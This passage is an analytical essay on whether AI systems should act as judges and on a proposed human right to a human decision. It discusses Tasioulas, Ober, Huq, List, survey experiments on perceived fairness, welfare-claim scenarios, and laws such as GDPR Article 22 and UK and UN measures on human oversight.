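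For *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia surveyed 1,710 Americans in September 2020. Each read one version of a story about a man called John Smith, who loses a dispute over a damaged camera, is refused bail on a drugs charge, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories also varied at random in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether others could work out how the decision was made. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

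On average, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points less fair than the human. A hearing added 0.30 points and an understandable decision 0.31. A second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points. There, a hearing added 0.29 points and an understandable decision 0.30. Participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

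Two of the findings are awkward for Tasioulas's view. A hearing improved the algorithm's rating by about as much as the human's, although he thinks a hearing before a machine lacks the mutual recognition that makes a trial valuable. The gap between the human's and the algorithm's ratings was also not significantly larger for a manslaughter sentence than for a camera refund, although only the sentence carries blame.

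Chen and colleagues also estimated what produced the gap in the bail story. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of it, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, the sense that the judge understood John's perspective for 12 per cent, and the sense that he had a chance to speak for only 2 per cent. So people seem to have rated the algorithm lower largely because they expected worse decisions from it, even though the story described both judges as highly accurate. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the experiment could not check. Answerability could explain part of the remaining 30 per cent or so, but Chen and colleagues did not ask participants whether it mattered to them that someone took responsibility.

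Later experiments again found that people rate AI judges as less fair than human ones. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) also report that people saw little difference between human judges and humans working with AI. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants. Having a human judge review the algorithm's recommendation and make the final decision closed the gap, even when the review was minimal, although only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

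Minimal review gives a litigant very little of what Tasioulas describes. The third commitment requires the judge to conclude that this decision accords with the law, and someone who approves a draft after a glance has not done that. Most participants either did not notice the difference or wanted something less demanding than answerability in his sense.

In an online experiment described in *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a person to decide how to redistribute money. Yet they rated the decisions more favourably when humans had made them.

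### A feeling or a value?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein discuss resistance to algorithms in a chapter called "Dignity". They write that people want to meet a decision-maker who can consider their circumstances, and that officials who lose their discretion may feel like "cogs in a machine". They treat these feelings chiefly as obstacles to introducing algorithms, which helps explain why they mostly recommend algorithms as aids. But they insist on the principle that "the goal of judgment is accuracy, not individual expression."

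Tasioulas thinks they have overlooked a real value. They connect dignity with the freedom to depart from rules, but a litigant can want an answerable judge even when the judge follows the rules exactly. He finds "more than a grain of wisdom" in the offenders' preference, which he takes to be partly a wish for a fellow human being to judge them and take responsibility for the judgment. He leaves open how much this should count against a gain in accuracy.

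Survey results cannot be used to decide between Sunstein's and Tasioulas's views, because on both views many people will feel less fairly treated by a machine. The two disagree about whether that feeling responds to something that matters. If everyone came to accept AI judges, Sunstein could conclude that the resistance had been mere habit, while Tasioulas, who rejects the idea that ethics is about satisfying preferences, could conclude that people had stopped noticing a loss.

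But Tasioulas cannot ignore the surveys altogether. If the offenders' preference for a human is evidence of a value, other people's contentment with an algorithm, or with a cursory review, is some evidence against it. Researchers could test whether people still prefer a human when they believe the machine is more accurate, as Dhami's offenders apparently did. If the preference mostly disappeared, Tasioulas would have to rely on the argument about autonomy alone.

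### Could a machine have rational autonomy?

That argument assumes that a machine cannot weigh reasons about its own goals. Tasioulas briefly defends this assumption by drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who takes seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Russell understands intelligence as skill in achieving goals, whatever they are, so an AGI could have the ultimate goal of making as many paper clips as possible. Tasioulas infers that even such an AGI would lack rational autonomy, which includes judging whether a goal is worth pursuing.

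The claim that machines cannot judge their own ends follows from Russell's definition of intelligence, but a definition cannot establish what future machines will be able to do. Tasioulas himself raises a difficulty for the claim in a footnote. Russell doubts that there are objective values, because humans, iron-eating bacteria and every other species would have to agree on them. Tasioulas rejects that requirement and asks why a truly superintelligent system would not recognise objective values. If it would, at least one kind of machine could judge its own ends.

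Tasioulas limits the claim to AI "as we currently know it" and the type of AGI that Russell and others expect. In a 2021 interview with the Greek news site ot.gr, he said that many AI systems, such as driverless cars, already have autonomy in a minimal sense. In the 2024 Aristotle white paper, he and Ober warn against assuming fixed limits to what AI could become.

The philosopher Christian List takes the other side in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He argues that any system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, if it has alternatives to choose from, and if its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. To find out whether a system meets these conditions, he says, we should ask whether we need to see it in this way to explain its behaviour. We explain a raised hand in a committee by the intention to vote yes, even though neurons also produced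 the movement. Similarly, describing an AI system's algorithm does not rule out also describing the system as an agent that chooses. Many philosophers regard free will as a precondition of moral responsibility, but List does not claim that any current system has it.

If List is right, Tasioulas cannot dismiss machine judges just because they run on algorithms. But List's conditions are easier to meet than Tasioulas's. For List, a goal can be a state of affairs the system represents as its target, so a paper-clip maximiser that chose between two factories might have free will without evaluating whether paper clips are worth making. List's discussion of Martin Luther comes closer to what Tasioulas wants. Luther, refusing to renounce his criticism of the Church, supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other". List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which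 he was not prepared to do. A machine judge would need values it could examine and keep as Luther did.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) denies that language models have anything of the kind, arguing that statistical correlations govern their behaviour and that they neither evaluate reasons nor endorse what they write as commitments. The point about statistics is weak if List is right that one system can have several true descriptions. The point about endorsement is harder to answer, because a model can write that it stands by a judgment without being bound to anything. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, adds that he confuses the ability to function independently with the freedom that responsibility requires, and that his account could help people shift blame onto algorithms.

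There is also the practical obstacle that an AI judge can be changed after it rules. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) notes that people can upgrade a digital system or instruct it to change its characteristics, and concludes that public bodies must keep AI within networks of responsible humans. A tenant who challenged last year's ruling might find that the court's supplier had since replaced the model or rewritten its instructions. Human judges also retire and change their minds, but nobody else can rewrite their convictions overnight. A court could reduce this problem by preserving the version that made each decision, but it would then have only a record of the judge, rather than a judge who still stood by the ruling.

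In the Aristotle white paper, Tasioulas and Ober also argue that nobody should try to build a machine with full human reason, and that using one as a tool would be wrong because it would repeat Aristotle's mistake of thinking that some people are slaves by nature. But human judges are not tools of the governments that appoint them, and a machine that could weigh its own ends could presumably accept or refuse an appointment as they do. Such a machine could make all three commitments, but the people it judged might still want a human judge.

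## The proposed human right to a human decision

In *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), Ober and Tasioulas argue that people should sometimes have a right to a human judge, and that the right should extend beyond the courts. It would apply to decisions that significantly affect other people's rights, duties or basic interests. Their examples include hiring someone, sentencing an offender, granting a loan or a welfare benefit, admitting a student to university and deciding which patients to treat first.

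For some of these decisions, the right would forbid AI from deciding. For others, AI could decide, but people could opt out in advance and have a human decide, or appeal to a human afterwards. Ober and Tasioulas do not say which arrangement suits which example.

Ober and Tasioulas propose first of all a moral right to a human decision, which each human being would have whether or not any law recognised it. A court that let a machine pass sentence would breach this right and so wrong the offender, as well as following a bad policy. They add that the moral right gives states a basis for putting a matching right into international human rights law. One can accept either proposal without the other. Someone might agree that the moral right exists but think national legislation would protect it better than a treaty. Someone else might want the legal right purely as a safeguard against faulty software,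 and deny that a correct decision by a machine wrongs anyone.

### A welfare claim under each form

To see how much the choice of form matters, suppose that 1,000 people, including a woman called Ana, claim a disability benefit in the same week. An AI system could decide every claim by the next day. The agency's officials can decide 125 claims a month, so they would need eight months.

- If the right forbids AI decisions, every claim goes to an official. Ana may wait eight months, and if she has no savings she may lose her home before anyone reads her claim.
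- If the right lets people opt out, Ana can have the AI's answer tomorrow or join the queue for an official. If 200 people opt out, the officials need about seven weeks. But Ana has to choose before she knows what the AI would decide, and only claimants with savings can easily afford to wait.
- If the right lets people appeal, everyone gets the AI's answer the next day. Suppose it refuses 300 claims and half of those claimants appeal. The officials then need about five weeks for the 150 appeals. Ana has her money at once if the AI accepts her claim. If it refuses, an official has to reconsider the claim and answer for the result.

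The shorter queues depend on the agency keeping all its officials. An agency that bought the system to save money might keep only enough to decide 19 claims a month, and an appeal could then take eight months again.

For welfare, a right of appeal seems the best of the three, because most people entitled to the money get it quickly. The Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, said in a 2025 address (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*) that AI already decides the amount of some pensions and benefits, and that society generally does not object. A right of appeal alone seems less suitable for prison sentences, because an offender might spend eight months in prison because of a machine's decision before any human considered the case.

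### Solidarity and mercy

The 2023 argument left a gap, because a conscious machine that could weigh its own ends might offer both answerability and reciprocity. Ober and Tasioulas call such a machine far-fetched, but they argue that it would still lack solidarity with people. Solidarity, which replaces reciprocity in their argument, is the fellow feeling and mutual understanding possible between beings who share the human condition. Human beings grow up, fall ill, depend on one another and die, and these facts help determine their reasons for acting. A conscious AI judge would not share that life, even if it took a sympathetic interest in it, as people do in the lives of animals.

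Ober and Tasioulas's main example is mercy. Tasioulas had set mercy aside in 2023 because it is distinct from the rule of law, but an argument for a human right can draw on other values. A judge who gives a lighter sentence to a man who suffered abuse as a child may think "there but for the grace of God go I". Engineers could program an AI judge to give the same sentence, but they think its significance would be different because it could not express one human being's response to another's misfortune. Similarly, a letter of condolence means more from a friend than from an automated service, even if the words are the same.

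One objection is that the fellow feeling could come from the people who wrote the law. Tasioulas pointed out in 2023 that legal rules can embody mercy, for example when sentencing guidelines make repentance a ground for leniency. A machine could apply such a guideline written by human legislators. Ober and Tasioulas do not discuss this, but they could answer, as Tasioulas did about answerability, that the legislators had a class of offenders in mind and never considered the individual offender.

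The thought "there but for the grace of God" is probably not unique to humans either. A conscious machine might reflect that it would have turned out cruel if its developers had trained it differently, much as the judge reflects on an abusive childhood. But the machine would not have a human life span. A judge who sends someone to prison for ten years knows from her own life what it is to have only a few decades, and what it would be to miss a child growing up. Solidarity therefore matters in sentencing, but much less in a decision about a loan, where few applicants expect mercy from the bank.

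Fellow feeling can also make decisions less equal. In Posner and Saran's experiment, a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced the federal judges. Tasioulas denies that discretion is noisy by nature, and says its noisiness depends on whether there are objective reasons to depart from a rule and whether judges reliably respond to them. The experiment is some evidence that judges also respond to other things. If they do, a defendant who makes a poor impression may get less mercy than he deserves.

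In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) makes a related argument that does not depend on mercy. When a court sentences someone to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, Susienka thinks the person deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake in that particular life and communicates the decision. Handing the decision to AI denies the person this respect, even if human experts would have decided the same way. Susienka adds that it harms those who hand the decision over, because they lose the capacity to make such judgments and give up some of their responsibility for their society.

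### From a valuable process to a right

In *On the Foundations of Human Rights*, Tasioulas (2015) describes human rights as moral rights that people have simply because they are human. He grounds them in universal human interests and in human dignity, the value of being a human being. These considerations give rise to a right only when they reach the threshold at which they generate duties in the case of all human beings. Many valuable things are therefore not rights. Everyone has an interest in having friends, for example, but strangers have no duty to befriend them.

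To establish a right to a human decision, Tasioulas must show not only that such a decision has value, but that everyone has an interest in it strong enough to justify the burden on others. He can defend the claim that everyone has this interest by appealing to rational autonomy.

The burden is the harder problem, since much of it falls on other claimants. In the welfare example, each person who opts out lengthens the queue for an official. In a country with few judges, a ban on AI courts could leave many people with no decision at all, and they have interests and dignity too. The threshold might then be met in a rich country but not in a poor one, which is awkward for a right that all human beings are supposed to have. Ober and Tasioulas reply that the content of the right can legitimately vary between cultures, as it does for other human rights. The right to a fair trial does vary, since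 some countries use juries and others do not. But every defendant is still supposed to get a trial, whereas variation in the new right could leave some people with no human decision.

A ban also needs more justification than an opt-out or an appeal. An opt-out or an appeal protects an interest that the claimant is free to waive, but a ban overrides claimants who would prefer the machine. Its defenders therefore need a reason that goes beyond what each claimant is owed. Two possible reasons are Susienka's concern for the people who hand decisions over and Tasioulas's fear that a society without human judges would lose the skill of judging.

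In 2023, Tasioulas accepted that his argument does not settle whether AI should replace judges, because the losses must be weighed against gains in speed and consistency. He expected the answer to depend on the area of law, the values at stake, the available resources and the local culture, and saw no reason to expect wholesale adoption or wholesale rejection. Ober and Tasioulas write that their considerations do not amount to "a conclusive defence" of the right or identify precisely which decisions it covers. They leave those details to democratic publics, with help from experts in fields such as law and medicine. They refer to a separate paper by Tasioulas, "A Human Right to a Human Decision", which was forthcoming in June 2024.

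Weighing cases one by one is compatible with having a right if a society does the weighing when it decides which kinds of decision the right covers. A right should protect people even when ignoring it would be convenient, so if this one covers sentencing, a court cannot deny one offender a human judge because the software is cheaper. Still, Ober and Tasioulas end their white paper by stressing the importance of recognising the right, which is a firmer recommendation than an admittedly inconclusive argument supports.

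Some of the right's aims may not require a right. A University of Oxford talk abstract suggests that broader principles of justice, which cannot be reduced to individual rights, may often achieve them better. For example, if an agency paid people like Ana a provisional benefit while they waited, they could choose a human decision much more easily, and they would not need a new right to receive the benefit.

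### A right to a better machine

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq argued against a general right of this kind four years before the white paper. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for it:

- human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population;
- people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in receiving reasons;
- the state might fail to act on proper reasons, or to treat people as individuals, when it relies on machines;
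- machine decisions might harm society more widely.

Huq concludes that none of these yields a general right to a human decision. He thinks a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, is typically a better answer to worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

In one of Huq's examples, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective system for finding defective water pipes in 2018. Under pressure from residents, it went back to human decisions, which found far fewer of them. In another, which Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman called Catherine Taylor, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

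The Flint case supports Huq, but the right that Ober and Tasioulas propose would probably not cover the search for pipes, because whether a pipe is defective doesn't depend on who looks for it. Taylor's case supports both sides. A better system might not have made the mistake, but a right of appeal would have entitled her to have a human look into it, so she wouldn't have had to rely on luck.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Huq rejects only a general right to a human decision, while Ober and Tasioulas defend a qualified one. But Huq's approach gives little reason to replace an accurate, unbiased and properly tested machine with a human, whereas Ober and Tasioulas think such a machine would still lack answerability and solidarity.

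Huq also holds that the proper limits on machine decisions depend on what the technology can do. In 2020 he thought it suited to high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, such as welfare, hiring and bail, but unsuited to many matters that courts resolve at trial. Language models have since decided simulated appeals at least as consistently as judges, so that limit is now much less restrictive. Limits based on solidarity would not change as the technology improves, because a more capable machine is still not human.

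### How new human rights enter the law

Even a sound moral argument does not put a right into law. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany (2023) asks how campaigners and lawmakers have justified new human rights. He finds that they have relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. He does not say that rights ought to be justified this way, so a new right could meet all three conditions and still lack a moral basis. A lack of political support also would not show that Tasioulas is wrong about the moral right.

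Tasioulas mainly makes moral claims. In a later white paper, Yuval Shany notes that existing human rights law cannot fully capture features unique to AI, including its "lack of humanity". According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany publishes white paper*, the protections he proposes include human decision-making where important interests are at stake.

For courts, however, existing law may be enough to secure a human decision. *AI in the Courtroom* argues that the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, read in the light of human dignity, strongly suggests keeping human judges at the core of the judicial process. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, reached a similar view in her 2025 report to the General Assembly. According to Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism,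 Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* (2025), she said that people have an independent and impartial tribunal only if they have access to a human judge. "Access" could mean a human judge from the start or only the chance to appeal to one.

Neither argument helps a jobseeker whose application no human ever reads. A new right would therefore add most to the law outside the courts, in areas such as hiring and lending. But mercy plays the smallest role in those areas, so the argument from solidarity is weakest there.

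Political support is growing for human oversight of AI, a less specific demand than a right to a human decision. On 6 October 2026, the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (2026), Shany describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to the effects of AI on human rights. Its preamble states that human dignity and human agency should remain central to AI, and refers to the need for "meaningful human oversight" and effective remedies. Oversight can require much less than a human decision. If an official checked one in every hundred of an AI's welfare decisions, the system would have human oversight, but the AI alone would decide the other 99 claims.

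The best-known legal rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Huq quotes its central provision, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Britain relaxed its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations automate most such decisions if people can contest them and obtain human intervention. This is close to the appeal form of the right. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community.

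### When AI only assists

The words "solely" and "determinative" leave a lot of room for software that advises an official who then decides. Ober and Tasioulas prefer this arrangement, since they think AI should primarily assist judges instead of replacing them. Stern warns that tools described as supportive can still have an important influence on outcomes, while a court continues to say that it does not use AI to make decisions. She calls the gradual spread of such tools "technology creep", and gives examples from several countries:

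- In Brazil, a system called VICTOR helps to filter appeals to the Supreme Federal Court by identifying whether they raise issues that matter beyond the parties.
- In China, a platform called Phoenix reportedly prepares an analysis of the case and a draft judgment, which the judge reviews and signs. One report says that courts have used it in more than 15,000 cases.
- In Singapore, the judiciary is considering AI that would give parties an early indication of the likely result in some common types of case.
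- In England, an appeal judge asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law, satisfied himself that the summary was accurate and used it in his judgment.

Stern connects this with congruence, because if nobody can tell what standards a supporting tool applied, it is doubtful whether the court followed the law as announced. She also cites Satterthwaite's warning that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions uncritically, can make the human's part in a decision ineffective.

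The English judge clearly made a human decision, because he could check the summary and it did not include a view on who should win. The Chinese judges may or may not have done so, depending on how they reviewed the drafts. In Brazil, if judges simply followed the filter, it would have determined the outcome of an appeal that no judge had considered. In Singapore, two parties might settle their dispute based on the AI's forecast, and then no judge would decide it.

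Huq argues that the distinction between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks, because people are involved in building any system, and that claims to a human decision are really about when a human takes part. For Tasioulas, timing matters because the people who built the system never considered Ana's claim. But a human who takes part at the right time may still do very little. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not enough. The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

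These conditions fit Tasioulas's account of a judge's commitment to a particular decision. If Ana appeals, the official should read her evidence, preferably before seeing the AI's reasons. The official should also be free to overturn the refusal, and able to defend the decision if they uphold it. Ana cannot easily check whether the official did this, and the experiments on fairness suggest that many people would be satisfied with a minimal review.

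The agency could learn more about whether officials think carefully about each claim by occasionally giving them a recommendation it knew to be wrong and seeing whether they noticed. Counting how often they disagree with the AI would not be enough, because if the AI were right 99 times in 100, an official who approved every recommendation would have almost the same record as a careful one.
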